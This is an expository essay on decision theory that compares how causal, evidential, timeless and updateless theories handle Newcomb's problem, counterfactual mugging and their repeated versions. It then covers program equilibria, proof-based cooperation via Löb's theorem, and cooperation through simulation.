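Two copies choose alike because they reason alike. A predictor may reason differently from the player, but what it does still depends on her choice, because it predicts that choice and acts on the prediction before she chooses. It can also reward her for something she would have done in a situation that never arose. The four decision theories differ more sharply on these deals than on the running game, and repeating the deals changes what some of the theories recommend but not others.

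### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives these sums, which are the usual ones.

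A CDT agent gives some probability *q* to the million being in box B. Her choice can't change what is in the box, so she values box B alone at $1,000,000*q* and both boxes at $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, and takes both. An EDT agent uses the predictor's accuracy. If it is *p* for either choice, she values box B alone at $1,000,000*p* and both boxes at $1,000,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000. At 99% accuracy, these values are $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes only box B whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

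TDT and UDT agents also take one box if the predictor runs their computation or reasons through it, since the predictor's calculation then has the same output as theirs. Yudkowsky presented this as one of TDT's advantages over CDT. If the predictor only looked up how people from the player's home town usually choose, these agents would take both boxes, because the prediction would not depend on their computation. An EDT agent would also take both if she knew what her home town indicated about her.

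Agents who take one box usually leave with far more money than those who take both. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor gave them only an empty box and $1,000, and that they made the best choice available. They also know what to expect from the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT agent who expects box B to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

CDT's recommendation depends on whether the predictor fills box B before or after the player chooses. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case in which the predictor sometimes waits to see the choice before filling the box. A second, equally reliable predictor tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will fill box B after she chooses, or she will take only box B and the first predictor has already filled it. If she expects to take both, she concludes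 that her choice will determine what is in box B, so she should take only that box. If she expects to take only box B, she concludes that its contents are already fixed, so she should take both. A CDT agent can alternate between these conclusions indefinitely, while an EDT agent takes only box B.

### Two ways to repeat it

Suppose the player faces the same boxes in round after round, and the predictor simply assumes that she will do what she did last time. Box B is then full in any round if she took one box in the round before. Taking one box now costs her $1,000. If there is another round, which has probability δ, she will find a million in box B that wouldn't otherwise be there. A CDT agent therefore does at least as well by taking one box when

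δ × 1,000,000 ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ 0.001

She collects the million in the next round whether she then takes one box or two, so the calculation doesn't depend on her later choices. The threshold is cost divided by benefit, as it was for δ and for *r* in the running game.

A known last round does little harm here. With 100 rounds, a CDT agent takes both boxes in round 100, but in each earlier round she takes only box B so that it will be full in the next. Backward induction doesn't lead her to take both boxes sooner, because the predictor plays tit for tat throughout instead of reasoning back from the end. If box B starts full, she finishes with $100,001,000, compared with $1,100,000 if she had taken both boxes every time.

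The other theories agree with CDT in this version. An EDT agent remembers her last choice, so she already knows what is in box B, and her present choice gives her no more evidence about it. She takes one box for the sake of the next round, as the CDT agent does. A UDT agent would pick the same policy before the first round. That policy includes taking both boxes in round 100, because the predictor never looks at what she would do in that round.

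Suppose the predictor scans the player's brain again before each round and bases its prediction on that scan alone. A CDT agent takes both boxes every time, however likely another round is, because each scan is over before she chooses. Taking one box would cost her $1,000 and wouldn't improve later predictions, since the next scan would still show that she decides by CDT. Over 100 rounds with a perfect predictor she collects $100,000, while an EDT, TDT or UDT agent collects $100 million. Between rounds she would bind herself to take one box from then on, if she could.

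This assumes that her choices don't change what the scanner finds. If taking one box now made her slightly more likely to have a habit of one-boxing at the next scan, she would, as a CDT agent, count that as an effect of her choice. The habit would be worth about $999,000 to her in the next round, so she takes one box now if δ times the increase in the habit's probability is at least about 0.001.

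An EDT agent who has taken one box in every round can't tell from her own record whether the scanner works. She has to know how accurate the predictor has been with people who took two boxes, or how it makes its predictions. Similarly, a player who has always paid can't tell from her own record whether she faces a copy.

### Whether the two camps are answering different problems

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers are both right. Lewis had proved that Newcomb's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating, so Schmidt-Petri applied the standard results for that game. A player should defect in a single round and cooperate if the game goes on indefinitely, so she should take both boxes if she faces Newcomb's problem once and one box if it repeats indefinitely.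 In his view, people's intuitions differ because Nozick's description doesn't specify whether the problem repeats, and they imagine different versions.

This may well explain some people's intuitions, since a predictor with a long record sounds like someone a player might meet again, and in ordinary life a reputation for not grabbing everything is useful. But it doesn't describe the disagreement between the theories. EDT recommends taking one box even in a single round that the player knows will never recur. CDT recommends taking both boxes in every round of an endless series if the predictor scans her anew each time. Repetition matters to a CDT agent only if her present choice affects the contents of a later box, which repetition alone doesn't ensure.

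The game theory also gives Schmidt-Petri less support than he needs. Cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the standard results allow one-boxing but don't require it. He thinks the predictor's success is unsurprising, because two players who maximise their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike. That would explain why a predictor is right about people who take both boxes in a single round, but not why the predictor in Nozick's story is also right about people who take only one.

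A better reason to study repeated versions is that agents have to learn what situation they are in. CDT assumes that the agent already has a correct diagram of causes and effects, EDT assumes a correct set of conditional probabilities, and TDT assumes a correct account of which events depend on which computations. An agent with no other evidence can't find out in a single round whether her model is correct, but over many rounds she can compare what followed each choice.

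Reinforcement learning programs do roughly this. They try different actions and come to prefer those that have brought the most reward. If such a program faces the scanning predictor, and the predictor foresees even its experiments, it finds about a million after taking one box and about a thousand after taking both, so it settles on one box without needing a theory of acausal reasoning. The program can't distinguish an action that causes the box to be full from one that is only correlated with a full box. So although one could call it a causal reasoner, because it looks for what its actions bring about, the division between CDT and EDT is hard to draw for an agent that learns this way.

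A causalist can answer that the program has mistaken a correlation for an effect. An experiment would show this if the program chose by flipping a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee. The million would then be there equally often whichever way the coin landed, so taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more on average. What the program learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments, and both lessons are accurate for the conditions in which it learned them.

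An agent could also learn the right model without playing repeatedly herself, by watching other people play or hearing about the predictor from someone reliable. She would still be drawing on experience of similar cases, but she could then face Newcomb's problem once, fully informed, and the old disagreement would return.

### Arguments that CDT loses money

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent earns less than he could have, but he never ends up worse off than if he had not played. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which he does. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

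Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 with probability only 0.25, so he would lose $0.25 on average. An EDT agent therefore declines. A CDT agent reasons from what he believes before taking his own choice into account. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so the agent must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the money. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for $1, though once he has paid he believes, as the seller does, that it is probably empty.

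Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision, which turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse both boxes on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing Monday's offer and then buying neither box. An EDT agent who knew that he would switch to CDT on Tuesday would pay too, so the fault lies in what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

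The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which answers a causalist who denies that anyone could predict him well enough. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes. The better-looking box would then seem worth at least $1.05, while the box he bought would contain $0.945 on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against visitors to a website and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

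Tossing a coin would protect the buyer in the original version, but CDT rates it as, at best, equal to his best other option. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. CDT then recommends against tossing, which leaves him unprotected again.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* offers another reply, which concerns only the sequence. It defends CDT against a different two-stage case, Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. Box A is empty, and box B contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only box B. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

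| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, then bet it was right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, then bet it was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, then bet it was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, then bet it was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

She trusts the predictor, so at the second stage she will bet that it was right. Knowing this, a CDT agent takes one box if she thinks the predictor expected one, and both if she thinks it expected two. Either way, another sequence of choices pays $50 more whatever the prediction was, since the fourth row beats the first and the second beats the third. Causalists reject one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the player knows that taking both boxes would have given her more. Ahmed argues that if this is a good reason, it should apply equally to sequences of choices, and so count against the sequences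 that CDT itself recommends.

Schwarz replies that a player controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like another person's. Nobody thinks that two people in a prisoner's dilemma are irrational merely because both would have done better if both had acted differently. He admits that the result looks strange, since nothing relevant happens between the two stages and CDT would give different advice if she made both choices at once. His reply still seems enough to answer Ahmed's argument about sequences, but a CDT agent can end up with less money in this example. An EDT agent takes one box, bets that the prediction was right and usually leaves with $125, while a CDT agent who thinks the predictor expected two boxes usually leaves with $25. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT avoids this loss. Whether a player has settled on one box or both, her choice looks best to her,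 and in such cases his version recommends the option with the higher payoff, which here is one box.

The same reply defends Monday's payment in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sequence. If the buyer is going to make a bad purchase on Tuesday and can't stop himself, $0.20 is a fair price for avoiding it. But the reply doesn't defend Tuesday's purchase, which is a single choice and fully under his control. Choosing whole policies by CDT would stop him from paying on Monday, but he would still buy a box if the seller made only Tuesday's offer.

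A more promising repair would be for the buyer to judge each option by the least favourable probabilities he considers reasonable, instead of settling on one set of probabilities. Each box might well be empty, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities. A causalist who wants to keep two-boxing can adopt this rule, but would have to give up ranking options by ordinary expected payoffs.

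Causalists can also point out that EDT agents change their minds over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay, before looking, to commit herself to taking one box, since that would be evidence that she will find a million. Once she has seen the contents, her choice no longer gives her evidence about them, so she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the comparison but think CDT's change between Monday and Tuesday is worse, because the buyer learns nothing in between that could justify it, while the EDT agent at least has new information. The next problem concerns whether new information should change her choice.

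### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on tails. The predictor is honest. The player learns the rules only after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet the predictor again. The problem is whether she should pay.

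Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying gives her −$100 and refusing gives her 0.

A CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects. An EDT agent has already conditioned on tails, so her payment can't be evidence that she will get the $10,000, and she refuses too. A TDT agent recognises that the predictor's calculation and her own choice are the same computation. But she updates on tails before she chooses, and in every situation she still considers possible, that computation only affects whether she loses $100, so she also refuses. Yudkowsky thought that an agent who expected many such offers would turn itself into one that pays, but admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer.

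A UDT agent asks what follows if her program returns "pay" when its input is "the coin landed tails". That output affects two cases, and she gives each a weight of 1/2. In the tails case, which she now faces, returning "pay" costs her $100. In the heads case, the predictor calculates that she would return "pay" on tails, and she receives $10,000. She pays because she still counts the heads case, even though she knows the coin landed tails.

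The predictor needn't be perfect. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai requires only that returning "pay" make the predictor sufficiently more likely to forecast payment. With these sums, an increase of one percentage point is enough, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. The threshold is again the cost divided by the benefit, but here the cost and the benefit belong to different cases, only one of which ever happens.

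### Paying after a known loss

Many people find it absurd to pay in Nesov's problem. Schwarz makes the same kind of objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a case of blackmail. A man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and he is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane. The man has already been threatened and can't choose otherwise, just as the player in Nesov's problem can't choose to have the coin land heads.

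An updateless agent can reply that the objection judges her policy by only one of the two cases it was meant for. One of Nesov's readers suggested imagining the other case, in which the predictor tells her that it would have given her $10,000 but found that she would have refused to pay $100. She would then wish she were someone who pays. Since the two cases were equally likely, it seems arbitrary to judge her only by the one in which paying costs her money. But Schwarz need not find this arbitrary, because only one of the cases is real. If the agent cares only about what she really gets, that is a good reason to treat them differently.

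A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, which LessWrong calls the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, makes a stronger case for paying. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives the player $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on both results gains $9,900 for certain, while an agent who ignores the case that didn't happen keeps her $100 and gets nothing more. The second agent does worse in the real world whichever way the coin lands, so her loss doesn't depend on counting money from the result that didn't happen.

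This shows that ignoring unrealised cases can cost an agent money, but it doesn't quite show that an agent should pay in Nesov's problem. A player in the symmetrical version might pay because she expects to reason the same way after heads as after tails, so that paying now is evidence that she would have paid then, and she does receive the $10,000. In Nesov's problem nobody who sees tails receives anything, so an agent who cares only about the actual outcome has no such reason to pay. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts, and this seems right for a deal that happens only once.

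Intuitions about single deals are hard to trust because familiar examples usually belong to longer relationships. One reader compared the problem to a friend who, without asking, spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery and picks the wrong one. Most people would probably pay him back. But another reader noted that they will see the friend again, and repaying him encourages him to take similar chances for them. Nesov ruled out such reasons by making the deal unique.

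### Repeating it with a new coin

Suppose instead that the predictor comes back with probability δ after each round and tosses a new coin each time. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky argued that one should then pay to improve the chance of getting $10,000 in the next round, and paying seems right under CDT too. Whether it is depends on how the predictor makes its forecast, as with Newcomb's boxes.

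If the predictor expects the player to do whatever she did the last time it asked, paying has an ordinary effect. It earns her $10,000 for each head that comes up before the next tail. The expected number of such heads is δ/(2 − δ), so paying is at least as good as refusing when

10,000 × δ/(2 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 2/101

which is just under 2%. If the predictor instead examines her afresh each time, a CDT agent refuses in every round.

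TDT and EDT agents can have a reason to pay even when the predictor examines them afresh. Suppose the player remembers no earlier rounds and can't tell one round from another, so that every request for money gives her exactly the same input. The computation she runs now is then also the one that the predictor will check if a later coin lands heads. Paying costs her $100 now. It also makes every later round worth $4,950 on average instead of nothing, because she will pay in those that land tails and collect in those that land heads. She can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so counting only money still to come, she pays when

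4,950 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

This also gives a δ of at least 2/101. She accepts that the present coin landed tails and counts that round as a loss, but she pays because of future coin tosses.

Now suppose that the predictor announces the number of each round. Under Dai's definition, a choice settles the program's output for one exact input, and "tails in round 7" is a different input from "tails in round 8". If a TDT agent sets only the output for round 7, she gains nothing by agreeing, because the predictor would have consulted that output only if the coin had landed heads in that round, and it didn't. She will settle her output for round 8 separately when she gets there. So she refuses in round 7, and for the same reason in every other round. The number separates her decisions, just as the roles of guard and inmate separated those of the two copies in the running game, and a memory of earlier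 rounds would have the same effect. She could avoid the problem by treating all the rounds as one computation that ignores the number, but TDT has no agreed rule for when she may do this.

An EDT agent is less sensitive to the number. She asks how much paying in round 7 tells her about what she would do in later rounds. If paying now raises the chance of her paying in each later round by *s*, the condition becomes

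4,950 × *s* × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

A number on the invitation hardly affects how she reasons, so *s* may be close to 1. With δ at 0.5, an *s* of about 0.02 is enough.

This reason disappears if she knows which round is the last. In round 100 there are no later coins, so she refuses to pay after tails. In round 99 she knows that she would refuse in round 100, so paying now can't be evidence that she would pay then, and she refuses again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as it did with backward induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

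A UDT agent would pay even if there were no later rounds. For each round, she compares a $100 loss on tails with a $10,000 gain on heads, both weighted by the chance of reaching that round, and the comparison favours paying every time.

| Theory | Rounds indistinguishable, end uncertain | Rounds numbered, end uncertain | Rounds numbered, last one known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
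| **EDT** | Pays if δ is at least 2/101 | Pays if *s* and δ are high enough | Refuses |
| **TDT** | Pays if δ is at least 2/101 | Refuses | Refuses |
| **UDT** | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The table assumes that the predictor examines the player afresh before each round.

### Repeating it with the same coin

Repeating the deal gives an updating agent no reason to pay if the predictor never tosses another coin. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor who tosses a coin once and, because it landed tails, asks for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the player $10,000 each week that the player would have paid on tails. EDT and TDT agents never pay, because once they know the coin landed tails, they know they will never receive anything.

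A UDT agent pays every week, because by her prior beliefs each week's deal is worth $4,950. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 because of a result she has known about for two years. Many people who would pay once start to doubt the policy at this point. The post makes the case even harder by replacing the coin with a digit of a mathematical constant. Before she knows the digit, she may give each value a probability of 1/2, even though only one was ever possible.

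The post's objection is that an agent who never updates may be unable to learn. Decision theorists usually give the agent a prior that fits the problem exactly, with a fair coin and one predictor. A realistic agent must start with a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange possibilities, and in any of them someone may reward her for behaving differently in the situation she is really in. Readers of Nesov's post had imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If the agent's prior probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first is *p*, refusing is worth $10,000*p* and paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*), so she should refuse if *p* is above about 0.33. Meeting the first predictor doesn't change this, because a UDT agent keeps the weights she started with.

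To illustrate what learning would require, the post suggests a compromise in which the agent follows UDT but updates on every fact after a delay of, say, ten weeks. If the predictor keeps using one coin toss, she pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000 in total, and then stops. If it tosses a new coin every week, she keeps paying because she has not yet updated on the latest result. This matches the intuition that she should honour a bargain based on a recent toss but treat an old result as a settled fact.

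But the compromise gives up every week after the tenth, and by her prior, before the single coin landed, each of those weeks was also worth $4,950. She would have no reason to give them up if she trusted her prior completely, but the post argues that she shouldn't. The $4,950 is a good reason to pay only if the prior describes the situation correctly, and an agent who began with a broad prior has grounds to think her later beliefs are better. The post doesn't claim that rationality requires a rule like the ten-week one, and nobody has yet shown which facts an agent should update on, or when.

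## Treating a single round as one of many simulated rounds

When the game repeats, a player can make her cooperation depend on the other player's earlier moves. A single round has no earlier moves, but if the players leave their decisions to computer programs, one program can sometimes read the other's code and work out what it will do. It can then respond to a move the other program hasn't made yet, which gives the players some of the incentives of a repeated game.

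### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, the players simultaneously submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs whether to pay, and the players receive the ordinary payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had studied such games in the 1980s.

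All three proposed the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical code and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 1. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 0. So even a CDT agent has a reason to submit this program if she expects the other player to. She doesn't have to believe that they reason alike, because her choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

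Tennenholtz extended this into a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. Players can write into their programs any joint plan that gives each player at least the minimum she can guarantee herself, along with a punishment for anyone who submits different code. As in repeated games, it is then difficult to choose among the many equilibria.

They also have to write exactly the same code. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld points out that one extra space would make two copy-checking programs defect against each other. The same would happen if one program stated the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate".

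### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. The simplest way is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both players submit a program like this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

A program can avoid the loop by searching for a proof instead. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes a program called FairBot, which checks all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the length limit is high enough, two FairBots cooperate with each other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them were wrong at first. It is natural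 to expect both searches to fail, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Each program would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it too.
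3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
4. So *P* has a proof, both programs find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 3 is surprising. A consistent proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway, though we might expect a good system to prove it for every statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that did so could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

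The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, and by combining the two it can prove *P*. By step 2, *P* is then true. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true, which is equivalent to *L*. We have therefore proved *L*, so *L* is provable, and *P* follows.

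The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program can't search through infinitely many. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, and the two programs' limits can differ as long as both are high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory of such programs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean has checked every outcome the paper reports, though some of these theorems assume an answer to an open question about proof length.

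If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit a FairBot. If an opponent defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the FairBot defects too and the opponent gets 0. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Looking for a proof of cooperation matters, because Löb's theorem works just as well for defection. If two programs defect whenever they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both defect.

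A later program, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. Against an exact copy, this is easy to prove without Löb's theorem, since both halves of the statement describe the same output. The program implements the argument for cooperating with a copy, and it still works if one copy's code has an extra space.

All these programs can cooperate only with opponents they can prove things about. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*), but it is usually possible to run one.

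### Simulation with a random stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Suppose both players submit this program. The first program either cooperates at once or simulates the second, which either cooperates at once or simulates the first, and so on. The chance that the chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain is certain to end. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average, and the chance that it reaches fifty is about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 1.

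Now suppose that one player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability *p* when it faces Oesterheld's. His program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The player who switched gets 2 whenever it cooperates and pays 1 whenever her own program does, so she expects

2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

If ε is less than 1/2, this is largest when *p* is 1, and she gets 1. If ε is exactly 1/2, she gets 1 whatever *p* is. So no reply beats cooperation when ε is at most 1/2. If ε were 0.6, she could get 1.2 by always defecting.

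His program cooperates for certain if hers does, and with probability ε if hers defects. The difference between these probabilities, 1 − ε, must be at least 1/2, the same threshold as for *r*. With other payoffs, 1 − ε must be at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which the benefit is three times the cost, so there ε can be as high as 2/3.

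He also proves that his simulating program and the proof-searching programs cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies its opponent, so it is easy to prove that it cooperates if FairBot does, and Löb's theorem then applies as before. The table gives the average result in the running game for the program named at the start of each row, with ε = 0.1.

| | Against a copy-checker | Against FairBot | Against a simulator | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
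|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checker** | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Simulator** | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |

FairBot and the simulator both pay a program that always cooperates, although they could get 2 by keeping their money. Filan finds this disappointing, since many simple programs, and most objects in the world, behave the same way whatever anyone does to them. One remedy is PrudentBot, which pays only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

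Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting such a program is wise. The program's author might have chosen at random between several programs, where the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that meets the first might therefore be in a simulation run by the second, which will defect if the simulated program exploits the first. This matters more against an expert on program games, who might have planned such a test, than against most entrants in an online tournament, who probably haven't.

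### Why 1 − ε acts as a continuation probability

If we number the runs from the innermost outwards, the chain of simulations looks like a repeated game of tit for tat. In round 1, a program cooperates unconditionally, and in each later round, a program copies the other's previous move. Each round is followed by another with probability 1 − ε, so 1 − ε corresponds to δ, and the condition ε ≤ 1/2 is the same as the earlier condition δ ≥ 1/2.

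The only difference between the two games is that in the program game only the outermost run makes a real move, so only the last round determines the payoffs. This doesn't affect the incentives. Round *t* takes place with probability (1 − ε)^(*t* − 1), and it is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1). Every round therefore has ε times the weight it would have in a repeated game where all rounds counted, and multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which strategy is best. With ε at 0.1, two players using tit for tat would expect a total of 10 in the repeated game and 1 in the program game. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 1 in total, and the simulating program loses an average of 0.1.

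A player can turn other strategies for the repeated game into programs in the same way, but only if they depend solely on the opponent's last move. Permanent punishment doesn't qualify, because it depends on the whole history. Neither does "win-stay, lose-switch", under which a player repeats her last move if the other cooperated and changes it otherwise, because it also depends on her own last move. A program would need at least two simulations to follow either strategy. If every run starts two more with probability 0.9, it starts 1.8 on average, so the simulations tend to multiply, and the chance that they ever finish is only 1/9. The same thing happens in a game with three players if each program simulates both of the others.

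Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Both programs receive the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before 0.04, so both programs act as if they were in round 4. To find out what happened in round 3, each runs both programs on the sequence with the first number removed. Removing two numbers gives round 2. Removing three gives round 1, where 0.04 comes first and the programs make their opening moves. No chain of simulations can be more than three deep, however many simulations each program starts. The programs can avoid repeating a great deal of work by storing the result for each round.

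With this method, a program can follow any strategy for the repeated game, including permanent punishment. Cooper and colleagues prove that the folk theorem for repeated games carries over to these programs if ε is small enough. The method requires all the programs to use the same random sequence in the same way, though they still halt if their values of ε differ.

If the programs have no shared source of random numbers, each simulates its own history, so one may simulate a defection and punish it while the other simulates only cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates, who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One of them can gain by defecting with probability 3/4, because the other two can stop her only by acting together, and they detect her defections independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only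 on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game. The running game is easier, because each player's payoff is what she gains from the other's move minus what she loses by her own. They show that the folk theorem holds for games of this kind even without shared randomness.

### When the simulated player can tell

In these program games, a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, because it receives the same kind of input as in the real game. It can count the rounds before its own but not those after, like a player who doesn't know when a repeated game will end.

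The same uncertainty can give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate even if she makes her own decision instead of submitting a program. Suppose she faces Oesterheld's program, which can run an exact simulation of her. On average, each game contains one real run of her and 1 − ε simulated runs. If this run is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1. If it is a simulation, cooperating makes the program cooperate, which gives the real player 2. If she gives equal weight to every run, and in each run cares about what the real player gets, she cooperates when 2(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can again be at most 1/2.

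This reason disappears if she knows which run is real. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates two agents playing a prisoner's dilemma and shows the result to the real pair before they choose. The simulated agents have no such device, so an agent who sees a result knows that she is real and that her choice can no longer influence the other agent. Both real agents defect, even if they have watched their simulations cooperate.

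Kovarik and colleagues then give the simulated agents their own device, which shows them a further simulation, and so on. Each device has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to run, so the chain eventually ends. An agent who has watched seven nested simulations can't tell whether someone else is watching her. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, with a continuation probability of 0.99 in this example. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so are unfair arrangements, such as one where an agent has to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. If everyone knows that the devices can run at most 100 nested simulations, backward induction applies again, starting from an agent who has watched all 100 and so knows that she is real.

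Even a rough idea of which run is real can be enough to undermine cooperation. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a player facing Oesterheld's program sometimes notices a sign that she is in the real game. It appears with probability *d* when she is, and with probability *f* when she is in a simulation. If she pays except when she sees the sign, she expects

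1 + *d* − 2(1 − ε)*f*

compared with 1 if she always pays. With ε at 0.1, she gains by watching for the sign if it is more than 1.8 times as common in reality as in simulations. If it never appears in simulations, even a tiny chance of seeing it in reality is worth using. Anyone who wants to obtain cooperation by simulation therefore has to make the simulations very hard to recognise.

### Treating similar decisions as earlier rounds

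Few agents can run an exact copy of the agent they are dealing with. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018), a LessWrong post by Abram Demski, argues that agents can treat a single round as one of many without an exact copy. For example, a chess player might consider moving her bishop, imagine how the game would go, see that she would lose, and make a different move. Her real move depends on how the imagined game would have ended, even though that game never took place. In Demski's terms, her decision comes later in "logical time" than the imagined game.

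He thinks agents predict what will happen in a new situation by examining similar ones that are simple enough to work through. They can treat these as earlier rounds, and so play tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once. His similar situations include the same game between players who have had less time to think. A player might first consider what two people would do on impulse, then what they would do after thinking about that, and so on. The other player may think for longer than she does, so her decision may be one of the earlier rounds that the other player is responding to.

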